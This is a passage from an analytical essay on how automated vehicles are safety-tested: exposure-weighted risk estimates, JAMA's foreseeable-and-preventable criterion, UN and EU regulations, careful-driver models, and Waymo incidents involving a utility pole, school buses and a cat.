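| The same model fitted to other data | 70 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
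| Reinforcement-learning agent | 157 million | 5.7 million | 3.7 million |

Testing with the adjusted mixture was 43 to 46 times faster than testing in natural traffic, far less than the speedups of thousands of times reported elsewhere. The standard driver model was also one of the three surrogates, an advantage that testers of a real vehicle never have.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same line of work, proposes a test for independent assessors to use. The surrogate is a model of a human driver. At each moment, the test multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre another vehicle could make by the probability that the surrogate would crash as a result. It adds up these products for each vehicle and makes the vehicle with the highest total behave more dangerously.

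A human surrogate may crash in different situations from a machine. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that ordinary conditions account for a large share of total risk, though not that they are especially dangerous, because most driving takes place in them. It is therefore unsafe to assume that they contribute no risk. Yet a second test in the same proposal, which checks basic driving skills, gives "trivial" cases a risk of zero and never runs them.

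Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the crash-rate test to Autoware, one of the open autopilots that Li and colleagues had examined. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test town, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault that a list of dangerous scenarios would probably have missed. Autoware planned a new route and then got stuck when another car strayed slightly into its path at a roundabout, but only if the two cars were in particular positions. The developers have since fixed the fault.

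These results are weak evidence of how well the method works for a safe vehicle. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so about 33,000 miles of natural simulated traffic would have produced 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Autoware also received the true positions of all objects instead of having to detect them, so the estimate leaves out crashes that perception errors would cause.

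### Traffic that never crashes

The weights *p*/*q* are only as accurate as *p*, which usually comes from a model of human traffic. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) points out that many simulators use simple driver models, developed to reproduce traffic flow, that are not very realistic when vehicles come into conflict. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* explains that a simulation can underestimate the crash rate if its distances between cars in a roundabout and cars about to enter it do not match the real ones.

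In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise the common assumption that drivers' deviations from their expected acceleration follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This distribution fits everyday driving but greatly underestimates how often extreme braking and acceleration occur. Across their datasets, deviations of more than five standard deviations were on average about 71,000 times as common as it predicts. If a tester used the normal distribution to estimate exposure, a manoeuvre that happens once in 10,000 opportunities could appear to happen once in 710 million.

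In their simulation of human traffic, the normal distribution produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, although the real rate of about two per million miles would have produced about 70. They propose a distribution in which the probability of a deviation larger than *σ* is

*δ*(*σ*) = (1 + *σ* / *a*)<sup>1/*k*</sup>, with *a* > 0 and *k* < 0.

The proposed replacement for the normal distribution falls much more slowly in the tails. With it, the simulated rate was 3.1 crashes per million miles, not significantly different from the real rate. But the published test statistic implies that this figure is based on only about four crashes, so it is compatible with a rate of anywhere from roughly one to eight per million miles. The criticism of the normal distribution is better supported than the replacement.

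Liu and colleagues instead model human error directly. Their simulated drivers occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. These drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles in the test town, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The close match is weak evidence that the model is realistic, because they had adjusted the frequency of the errors to match real crash statistics. The total crash rate can be right even if the drivers make their mistakes in the wrong situations, which would give scenarios the wrong weights.

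### When exposure is good enough to use

The risk sum is better than a yes-or-no criterion when testers have to divide a budget, because it gives frequent failures more weight than equally severe rare ones.

A situation's share of total risk can also justify leaving it out of testing. A failure probability can't exceed 1, so a situation that occurs once in 10 billion scenarios adds at most one failure per 10 billion, however badly the vehicle handles it. If the total risk is one failure per million scenarios, that is at most 0.01% of the total. But testers have to add up the risk from everything they leave out, since 10,000 such situations could together account for the entire total. This argument also can't justify leaving out ordinary driving, which occurs in nearly every scenario.

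If the tester overestimates a scenario's exposure tenfold, its estimated contribution to total risk is also ten times too high, and running it more often in a simulator does not correct the error. If a type of scenario appears four times in a collection of recordings, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about a quarter to two and a half times the observed frequency. This is precise enough to rank it against a scenario that contributes 100 times as much, but not against one that contributes twice as much. For a type that never appears, the recordings give only an upper limit on its frequency.

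Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, measure the share of all possible scenarios that is dangerous for a vehicle. They count each scenario equally, so they need no exposure data. They argue that for two very safe vehicles this share gives roughly the same ranking as the crash rate, because the vehicles differ only in a few rare, borderline scenarios.

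But this works only if those scenarios are about equally rare. Suppose vehicle A fails in two scenarios that each occur once in a billion trips, and vehicle B fails in one that occurs once in a million. B fails in fewer scenarios, but its risk is 500 times as high. The share also depends on the limits of the scenario space. In their single-lane tests, Zhou and colleagues let the initial gap between the cars range from 5 to 100 metres. Raising the upper limit to 200 metres would add mostly harmless scenarios and make the same vehicle look safer.

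Testers with poor exposure data can calculate each scenario's contribution to total risk using the highest exposure consistent with the data. If even that contribution is negligible, they can leave the scenario out. Otherwise they should test it, without claiming to know its share of the risk.

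## Foreseeable and preventable events

Testers would have to decide which crashes a manufacturer must be able to prevent even if they knew every scenario's share of total risk. Regulators usually include a crash only if people could reasonably have foreseen the event and a competent, careful driver could have prevented the crash. Tests then have to cover only the events that meet both conditions.

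The conditions come from a 2019 document by the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) has turned them into a detailed test method. The current version, JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026), sorts events into four groups:

| | A careful driver could prevent the crash | A careful driver could not prevent it |
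|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The vehicle must avoid the crash | The vehicle should reduce the harm |
| **Unforeseeable** | Manufacturers should learn from the event and improve the system | Insurance and other safety nets deal with the consequences |

Only events that are both foreseeable and preventable count in the safety evaluation. JAMA expects manufacturers to do their best with the other three groups, but leaves them out of the tests.

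### Three premises

The argument for this limit runs as follows:

1. A manufacturer is responsible only for events that it could reasonably have foreseen.
2. Traffic data show which events those are.
3. A careful human driver sets the standard for which crashes a vehicle must prevent.

If all three are true, a crash in a foreseeable and preventable event shows that the vehicle is not safe enough, and a crash in any other event is no reason to fail it.

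The first premise resembles the law of negligence, and it gives engineers a task they can finish, since they cannot design for events that nobody can imagine. On the third premise, JAMA notes that criminal negligence cases commonly use the ability of an ordinary driver as the standard. JAMA sets a higher standard, based on a driver who is always alert and never hesitates. Real drivers often fall short of this standard, so JAMA expects vehicles that meet it to reduce accidents.

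The second premise is the most doubtful, because data on how often an event happened cannot show how rare it must be before a manufacturer may ignore it.

### Perception, traffic and vehicle control

JAMA does not rely on data alone to find scenarios, because even a large collection of recordings may lack something that will happen later. It starts with the three tasks of driving and looks for physical causes that could disturb each one:

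| Task | Examples of disturbances | How JAMA limits what a test must include |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Fog, low sun, a dirty sensor, a lorry that blocks the view | Legal limits, such as closing a road when visibility falls below 50 metres, and weather statistics |
| Decision | A car that cuts in, a vehicle that crosses the road ahead | Ranges of speed and distance from recorded traffic |
| Vehicle control | Crosswind, potholes, a slippery road, a puncture | Standards for road design and maintenance, and a friction coefficient of at least 0.3 |

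For traffic disturbances, JAMA combines four road layouts (plain road, merge, branch and intersection) with what the ego vehicle is doing and how another vehicle could get in its way. This produces 58 basic scenarios. Testers then add the other kinds of disturbance, such as rain that interferes with the ego vehicle's sensors while it has to avoid a car that cuts in.

This method can find a dangerous scenario before anyone has crashed in it. It also rules out many tests, sometimes on weak grounds. For example, JAMA combines two perception disturbances only if their physical effects could make each other worse. But a neural network might handle rain and low sun separately and still fail when they occur together, even if the two have no physical effect on each other.

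JAMA also drops some scenarios because it assumes a harder one covers them. When a large vehicle hides others on a bend, a hidden car close to the ego vehicle leaves less time to react than one farther away, so JAMA tests only the closer position. But Li and colleagues' simulations showed that passing a harder test does not guarantee passing an easier one.

The friction limit excludes most icy roads. JAMA takes 0.3, a typical value for a wet road, as the lowest friction coefficient at which a vehicle can reliably stay under control, and notes that ice and snow can reduce friction to 0.2 or less. But a car that skids on an icy bend at 80 km/h may not skid at 20 km/h, so a careful driver could prevent some of the excluded crashes by slowing down.

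### How often is foreseeable?

JAMA uses a motorway cut-in to show how to derive foreseeable ranges from data. Analysts search recordings for cases where a slower vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane no more than 100 metres ahead, with no other vehicle in between. They then estimate how often each combination of closing speed, gap and sideways speed occurs. Closing speed and gap are correlated, so analysts have to estimate their joint probability. Sideways speed is nearly independent of both, so analysts can multiply its probability by that joint probability.

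Suppose one in 1,000 cut-ins has a closing speed of about 10 m/s and a gap of about 20 metres, and one in 100 has a sideways speed of about 1.8 m/s. Then one in 100,000 cut-ins has all three. This combination is foreseeable if the threshold is one in a million, but not if it is one in 10,000. JAMA leaves the threshold to "considerations such as social acceptability".

The result also depends on how wide an interval "about" covers. If the analyst halves the width of the intervals for all three quantities, each combination becomes roughly eight times rarer. With the same threshold, cut-ins that were classed as foreseeable may then be classed as unforeseeable, although traffic has not changed.

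A frequency threshold also ignores severity. Almost any such threshold would exclude the loose wheel on the motorway, even though it accounted for 20% of the total risk in the earlier example.

JAMA defines "foreseeable" events as those that people can normally anticipate from past cases, the circumstances or expert knowledge, so the term covers more than frequent events. A driver behind a lorry with a badly tied load can foresee that the load may fall, even if no database contains such a case. JAMA excludes this situation from its tests until the danger is immediate, because it thinks manufacturers should compete on anticipation and considers uniform tests of it inappropriate. A vehicle that stays close behind the lorry until the load falls could therefore do as well in the evaluation as one that drops back early.

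Another objection is that the recordings show how people drove before automated vehicles were common. If drivers learn that these vehicles always brake for them, they may start to cut in more closely. A whole type of scenario is less likely to be missing, because JAMA derives its 58 scenarios from the geometry of the road, not from recordings, and wants manufacturers to collect incidents after launch and update their tests. But the ranges within each type still come from past traffic, so testers should extend them, especially towards smaller gaps, until they have recordings of people driving around automated vehicles.

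### The model driver

JAMA simulates a "competent and careful" driver to find out which crashes are preventable. When another road user creates the danger, this driver only brakes. JAMA leaves out steering because a swerve may endanger someone else, so a crash that a driver could have avoided only by steering counts as unpreventable.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that the other car is leaving its lane | When it has moved 0.375 m sideways | Recordings of how much cars normally weave |
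| Judge that the situation is dangerous | 0.4 s | Simulator tests with 20 ordinary drivers |
| Start to brake | 0.75 s later | Figure used by Japanese police and courts |
| Reach full braking | 0.6 s later | Tests with drivers trained in safe driving |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² | The same kind of tests, with 183 trained drivers |

The driver also does not judge a cut-in to be dangerous until time-to-collision has fallen to 2 seconds.

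The 0.4-second figure is open to question. Each driver in the simulator experienced two cut-ins, and took about 0.8 seconds to judge the danger the first time and 0.4 seconds the second. JAMA attributes the difference to the time taken to recognise the cut-in, which the model treats as a separate step. But by the second cut-in the drivers also knew what the experiment was about, an advantage that even an attentive driver on a real road does not have.

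A different standard applies when the ego vehicle creates the danger, for instance by changing lanes. It must then leave other road users enough room that they don't have to brake or swerve suddenly, so it can fail this standard even if no collision occurs.

### Where the line falls in one cut-in

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and a car at 20 m/s cuts in ahead of it, moving sideways at 1 m/s. The closing speed is 10 m/s. Measure the gap at the moment the other car has moved 0.375 metres sideways. Before the model driver has matched the other car's speed, the gap shrinks by:

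- 10 × (0.4 + 0.75) = 11.5 metres before braking starts;
- 10 × 0.6 − 7.6 × 0.6² / 6 ≈ 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, which reduces the closing speed to 7.7 m/s;
- 7.7² / (2 × 7.6) ≈ 3.9 metres under full braking.

The total is about 21 metres. If the gap is larger, the crash is preventable and a vehicle that crashes fails the test. If it is smaller, the crash is unpreventable.

A machine may react faster. Suppose an automated vehicle starts to brake after half a second instead of 1.15 seconds, but brakes in the same way. It needs only about 14.5 metres:

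| Gap | Model driver | Faster automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Avoids the crash | Avoids the crash |
| 18 m | Hits the other car at a closing speed of 6.7 m/s | Avoids the crash |
| 12 m | Hits it at almost 10 m/s | Hits it at 6.1 m/s |

The line depends much more on the reaction time than on the braking. In the braking tests, the 67 drivers without special training reached only 0.689 g, but using that figure would move the line by less than a metre. Using the simulator drivers' first reaction, 0.8 seconds, would move it by 4 metres, to 25 metres.

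JAMA's treatment of slow cut-ins has a similar effect. It converts the 0.4 seconds into a fixed sideways distance of 0.72 metres, based on a fast cut-in at 1.8 m/s. A car cutting in at 1 m/s takes 0.72 seconds to cover that distance. If the model driver waits that long, the line moves to about 24 metres.

The two-second rule causes a more serious problem at high closing speeds. At 20 m/s, the model driver needs about 47 metres after judging the situation dangerous, but time-to-collision does not fall to 2 seconds until the gap is 40 metres. Taken literally, the rule means this driver would hit a car that cut in 100 metres ahead, and the crash would count as unpreventable. No careful driver would wait that long to brake, so testers should not apply the rule at such speeds.

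### Four sets of rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties. An annex offers two driver models as guidance. One uses the same reaction times and braking as JAMA's, but its example charts stop at 60 km/h, where the closing speed cannot reach 20 m/s. The other represents a driver who anticipates danger and brakes gently at first.

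The main text of the regulation has a separate rule for cut-ins. If the other car keeps a constant speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the vehicle must avoid a collision whenever

time-to-collision > Δ*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where Δ*v* is the closing speed in m/s. At 10 m/s, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. This looks far stricter than the driver model's 21 metres, but the rule measures the gap later, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If that car is 1.8 metres wide and started in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it needs another 0.78 seconds to get there at a sideways speed of 1 m/s. Measured at the same moment as before, the limit is therefore 19.6 metres. If the car moves sideways at only 0.5 m/s, the limit becomes about 27 metres, and the driver model is now the stricter of the two. The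 same cut-in can thus be preventable by one part of the regulation but not by the other.

The international standard *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34502, 2022) applies to limited-access highways. It calls a scenario critical if it contains at least one factor that makes harm more likely or more severe. Its suggested goals include matching a careful driver and keeping the rate of dangerous behaviour below a set limit. It also asks testers to search for hazards not yet identified.

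*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* covers fully automated vehicles that operate in set areas, on set routes or in car parks. It requires them to cope with every reasonably foreseeable critical scenario, but its definition of "critical" includes "unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability of occurrence". A strict frequency threshold would exclude those conditions, so the two phrases are compatible only if "foreseeable" means that engineers can imagine an event, not that it happens often. The Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

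The newest UN rules cover automated driving much more broadly. WP.29 adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They consist of a regulation for approving vehicles and a global technical regulation. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists the first as number 185. Each country has to put the second into effect through its own rules (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 157 entered into force seven months after its adoption. At the same pace, Regulation 185 would take effect in January 2027.

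GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global technical regulation, describes a safety case in which the manufacturer has to show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks, real roads and monitoring after launch. Under this approach, manufacturers probably have to justify more themselves, including their choice of scenarios. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, calls the new rules the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation.

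| Rules | What the vehicle or its tests must cover | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | No collisions "that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" | In force |
| ISO 34502 | "Reasonably foreseeable risk factors that may lead to hazardous scenarios" | Published standard |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | "All reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios in the ODD" (2022 wording) | In force, as amended |
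| New UN global technical regulation, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs | Ability to "safely perform the entire Dynamic Driving Task" | Adopted; countries must put it into effect |

Both Regulation 157 and the EU regulation also require "anticipatory behaviour" before a situation becomes critical. A manufacturer that ran only JAMA's tests would therefore leave this requirement untested.

### How careful is the model driver?

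A driver model is a fair standard only if it resembles a careful driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* points out that nobody had checked the two models in Regulation 157 against human behaviour in real emergencies. The study simulated what each model would have done in 38 cut-in near-crashes from an American dataset of everyday driving. Both models behaved rather differently from the real drivers, and one generally braked later.

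The 38 cases are all near-crashes, so the real drivers avoided a crash in every one. A model that brakes later than they did may classify some avoidable crashes as unpreventable, which would excuse an automated vehicle for failing where people succeeded. But a sample of near-crashes leaves out the drivers who reacted too late and crashed, so it overstates how well people drive. The sample can show that some people did better than the model, but not how a typical careful driver would have done.

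### Crashes that only a machine could prevent

In the cut-in with a gap of 18 metres, the model driver crashes but the faster automated vehicle does not. By JAMA's standard, a third vehicle that crashed there would have done nothing wrong, even if it had the sensors and brakes to avoid the crash, which is hard to justify to the people in the other car.

Regulation 157 partly accepts the objection. It acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that a human could not, and requires the vehicle to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. The European Commission tells manufacturers to consider the state of technology, as well as careful human driving, when setting their safety targets.

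JAMA could answer that a common minimum has to be one that every manufacturer can meet, and that even this minimum should reduce accidents. That is a good reason not to fail a vehicle for crashing at 18 metres, but an authority could still run the test, publish the result and raise the minimum once most vehicles pass.

Human drivers can also be better than automated vehicles at anticipating events. A human driver may guess from a ball in the road that a child will follow, or from another driver's face that he has not seen the ego vehicle. If an automated vehicle misses such signs, comparing it with a driver model that reacts only to sideways movement and braking will not reveal the weakness. The human standard can therefore be too low for a machine's reactions and, in this simplified form, for its understanding of traffic.

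### Crashes that nobody could prevent

At 12 metres, both the model driver and the faster vehicle crash. Failing either for this would be a false rejection, but the faster vehicle hits the other car at 6.1 m/s instead of almost 10, which reduces the energy of the impact by about 60%.

JAMA requires vehicles to reduce harm when they cannot avoid a crash, yet it excludes foreseeable but unpreventable events from the evaluation. A vehicle that stopped braking once it calculated that a crash was unavoidable would break this requirement, but tests limited to preventable crashes would not reveal it. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the system does not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy in situations beyond the conditions in which the vehicle must avoid a collision. Testers can check this by running some unpreventable cut-ins and measuring the speed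 at impact.

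## Whose harm and which harms count

Before testers can apply any definition of relevance, someone has to decide which harms count and whose harms count. Almost everyone agrees that a slower impact is better than a faster one, but people disagree more about how much a cat's death, a broken traffic law or a danger that falls mostly on one group should count.

In Rakow's framework, engineers specify the harms as ranked goals. Most criteria for objects count only collisions as harms. The risk sum represents harm as severity, so a scenario with a severity of zero adds nothing to the sum, however common it is. Suppose a vehicle runs over a hedgehog on one trip in 1,000. Engineers can measure that rate and work out what it would cost to reduce it, but their measurements don't show whether the severity should be zero or higher.

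According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), official definitions usually describe safety as freedom from "unreasonable" or "unacceptable" risk. These definitions also leave open what counts as unreasonable, so someone has to judge it.

### The pole

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo robotaxi without passengers was pulling over in an alley in Phoenix when it hit a wooden utility pole. It was travelling at 8 mph, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. Nobody was hurt, but Waymo recalled the software of 672 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo's filing with the American road safety regulator, explains that such a crash could happen if four things were true together:

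1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception system had given it a low "damage score".
3. It was in the vehicle's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the vehicle would avoid.

The damage score works as a relevance criterion inside the vehicle. A score like this is useful because a car that braked hard for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it. But here the score was too low for an object that can wreck a car.

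A collision-based criterion would have included the pole. With a reaction time of one second and the accelerations used earlier, a car at 8 mph needs about 9 metres to stop, so a pole in its path is relevant from at least that distance. A planner-based measure might have left the pole out if testers had used Waymo's own planner, which may have ignored it because of its low score. A risk sum that counts only injuries would have given this crash very little weight.

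The fourth condition matters for test design because a tester who made the scene harder by adding a parked car beside the pole could have hidden the fault.

Almost any list of harms would include driving into a utility pole, so there is little to disagree about here. The software simply misjudged the pole. The next case is harder because nothing was damaged.

### The school bus

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's vehicles repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces this to a feature that keeps the vehicles out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an August release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of others, it sometimes classified a Waymo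 vehicle as blocking the school bus and moved it on. In Rakow's terms, the software had two goals in the wrong order, and the remedy stopped it from putting keeping out of the way above staying stopped for the bus.

Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions. It added that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people had remained fully functional as its vehicles passed the buses.

Under a metric such as time-to-collision, passing a stopped school bus is uncritical if no child is in the road. A reachability test would count a child at the kerb who could run in front of the car, but not the bus's stop arm, which is only a signal. Rakow's definition can include the stop arm if obeying traffic law is one of the goals. Even if the only goal is to avoid collisions, the stop arm may still matter, because part of the law's value is in protecting children who might step out from behind the bus,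 where neither a driver nor the car's sensors can detect them.

The lack of collisions when Waymo vehicles passed school buses is weak evidence that the passes were harmless. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions 19 violations documented by the school district in Austin, Texas, and six by schools in Atlanta. In one of them, the car started moving again while a student was crossing the street. Even if all 25 passes were alike, the absence of collisions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as one in nine passes.

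The problem continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, counts six vehicles that passed the bus, so the other five had human drivers. The software had requested the right information, but a test of the software alone would have left out the assistant who gave the wrong answer.

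NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 over "traffic safety violations", although it had recorded no crashes, injuries or deaths. In November 2026 it opened another to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

### Categories from a legal text

If breaking the law counts as a harm, perception has to make the distinctions that the law makes. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, derived these distinctions from the German road traffic regulations. They listed everything the regulations require of an ordinary car and noted which kinds of object each requirement concerns. Objects with the same set of requirements form one category. Trees and walls, for instance, belong together because a driver has the same duties towards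 both.

They then arranged the categories in a tree. The root contains objects for which the law requires nothing, and each branch adds requirements. If a category could hang from more than one branch, they compared the requirements that would still have to be added under each, and chose the branch for which breaking one of those requirements carries the heaviest penalty in the official catalogue of fines.

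The researchers identified 39 legal categories. About half are things a car doesn't collide with, such as locations, but these still matter because a car that mistakes a built-up area for a motorway, for example, will drive much too fast. When the researchers also considered how likely and how severe a collision would be, they had to add only six categories, because the law already distinguished between most of the road users who differ in vulnerability.

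Mori and colleagues' categories only partly match those in common datasets. nuScenes has 23 classes for object detection, and the largest number in any driving dataset they compared was 66, for labelling every pixel of an image. They report 49 legal and safety categories and 100 for perception, although the counts in their results add up to 45 and 80. By either count, a detector can score perfectly on such a dataset without making all the distinctions that a lawful driver needs. But more categories don't automatically make a car safer, and the researchers acknowledge that their scheme is based on argument and still needs validation in driving.

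The method would also have missed the decisive detail in the school bus case, because it has a category for buses but leaves out attributes that change over time, such as whether a light is flashing. It covers only German law, so a car trained on its categories may lack some that it needs in Texas.

Law can also supply a ranking of harms, which engineers lack. German traffic penalties typically rise from breaking a rule to hindering others and then to damaging property, and negligently injuring someone is a crime. Testers could use this as a rough severity scale, but it would reflect the choices of German lawmakers, who set the penalties to punish drivers, not to compare vehicles.

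### The cat

Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco ran over KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop on 16th Street. The company first said that the cat had "darted" under the car as it was pulling away. But Mission Local (2025) reported that security footage showed the cat had already been under the car for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched by the front wheel and tried to coax it out, and the car drove off seconds after she backed away.

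The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) adds that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath. A visibility cut-off would therefore have excluded the cat once it was under the car, while a reachability test would have included it if cats were on the list of objects to track. The cat limited the car's *safe* actions only if driving over a cat counts as unsafe, which is the point in dispute. In a risk sum that counts only harm to people, its death has a severity of zero. Mori and colleagues do consider animals, but they distinguish obstacles by whether hitting one is likely to injure someone, and by that standard a cat matters much less than a deer.

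If sparing animals is one of the goals, the woman becomes relevant in two ways. At first the car could have hit her, so any collision-based criterion would have counted her. After she stepped back out of the way, her behaviour still suggested that something was under the car. The car could also have kept the cat in memory, since witnesses had seen it sitting in front of the car for several seconds. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University and was speaking as an outsider, told Mission Local that autonomous vehicles do not keep objects in memory once they disappear beneath the vehicle. Waymo's software may work differently, and a test could show whether it does.

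That test would be worth running even for someone who gives animals no weight. A small child reaching under a parked car for a ball could be just as invisible, and an adult trying to pull her out might look much like the woman trying to reach the cat.

Nobody knows whether robotaxis kill more animals per mile than human drivers do. The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025) reports that cars kill hundreds of animals a year in the city, which does not keep an exact count. Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* lists two earlier cases in which robotaxis hit dogs there, and rightly says that three incidents, including KitKat's death, are too few for statistics. A risk sum can't include a harm that nobody records, so the harms to be counted have to be chosen before the data are collected.

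### Deaths and injuries only

One position limits safety to the deaths and injuries of people. This makes testing tractable because testers can leave out everything that can't hurt a person. It also makes it easier to compare vehicles, because police and hospitals have counted deaths and injuries for decades. Waymo does well on this measure, reporting 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. In San Francisco in 2024, human drivers killed 43 people and Waymo's cars killed none. Most of those 43 deaths got less attention than the death of the cat hit by a Waymo car.

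Every harm added to the list also needs a weight relative to the others. Suppose that over the same distance, vehicle A causes 10 injuries and commits 200 traffic violations, while vehicle B causes 12 injuries and commits 20 violations. A is safer if only injuries count, but B is safer if one violation counts for more than 1/90 of an injury. No experiment can determine that weight, and a manufacturer could argue for whichever value favors its own vehicle.

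A reader who replied to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* also raised a moral question, asking whether worse behaviour in a few rare situations is worth accepting if far fewer people are killed or injured overall. The reader pointed out that almost every human driver commits several violations a day. If regulators took autonomous cars off the road for such faults and people drove themselves instead, more people might die.

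### A longer list

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks that fewer injuries on average are necessary but not enough. In a talk, Koopman (2024) added that a vehicle should not transfer risk from one group to another or drive negligently, and that it should conform to safety standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which he wrote with the law professor William Widen, proposes new definitions of loss and risk. A loss includes injury or death to people or animals, damage to property, the environment or the vehicle itself, and wider harm to society. Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with its importance to those affected.

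The pole and the cat both count as losses under this definition, whoever was to blame. The school bus is covered by "safety constraints", which are limits a vehicle has to respect whatever its average record. Koopman and Widen accept that some losses may deserve a very low severity, so counting harm to the cat doesn't require treating it as seriously as harm to a child.

*How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* applies the same reasoning to blocking fire engines and driving against traffic. The person harmed by a blocked fire engine may be in a burning house several streets away, so collision-based criteria would not count that harm.

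The best argument for the longer list is that injury statistics arrive late. The school bus fault appeared with one software release, so the millions of miles driven before that release gave no warning of it. Koopman says a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. His estimate that Waymo passed school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers is much less certain. He calls it a back-of-the-envelope figure, Waymo says its cars did better than people, and Austin's buses carry cameras that catch violations that would go unnoticed elsewhere.

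Koopman also says it will be years before anyone knows how robotaxis affect safety overall. This claim is more convincing for deaths than for injuries, which are common enough to measure over far shorter distances. He concedes that judging robotaxis incident by incident is not the best approach on purely utilitarian grounds, but expects society to demand it.

The two positions partly agree on law-breaking. Someone who cares only about injuries can still test for school bus violations, because each violation endangers children and violations are far more common than injuries. But they would drop any rule that protected nobody, whereas under Koopman's constraints the rule would stay for as long as the people affected required it. The disagreement about who bears the risk is harder to resolve.

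### A rare group in an average

An average can improve while a small group becomes less safe, because a group that makes up a tiny share of encounters hardly affects the total. Suppose one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair, and the perception system has seen few wheelchairs in training. A new version of the software halves the risk for everyone else but doubles it for wheelchair users:

| | Other pedestrians | Wheelchair users | All |
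|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 99.8 million | 0.2 million | 100 million |
| Collisions, old version | 998 | 40 | 1,038 |
| Collisions, new version | 499 | 80 | 579 |

The average risk falls by 44%, but a wheelchair user is now 80 times as likely as another pedestrian to be hit in any one encounter, up from 20 times with the old version. Testers who divided their effort by share of total risk would have spent only about 4% of it on wheelchair users.

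Troubitsyna and colleagues also concluded that a purely statistical average is probably insufficient, partly because risk can shift between demographic groups. They noted that safety standards deal poorly with bias and fairness. Koopman co-organised the seminar, so this is not independent support for his view.

A regulator could set a maximum risk for every group as well as for the average. If no group's risk may exceed one collision in 5,000 encounters, the old version narrowly passes and the new one fails. But blocking the new version would mean 459 more collisions per 100 million encounters for as long as the old one stays in use. Someone who counts only total injuries would release the new version at once, while someone who objects to transferring risk would make the developer fix the wheelchair problem first. The objector would then have to justify the delay to the other pedestrians.

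Checking such a limit in ordinary traffic takes a long time. By the rule of three, showing that the collision risk per encounter with a wheelchair user is below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 such encounters without a collision. At the rate wheelchair users appear in ordinary traffic, that would take 150 million encounters with pedestrians. Testers can stage the encounters in a simulator instead, if it reproduces how a wheelchair appears in the sensor data.

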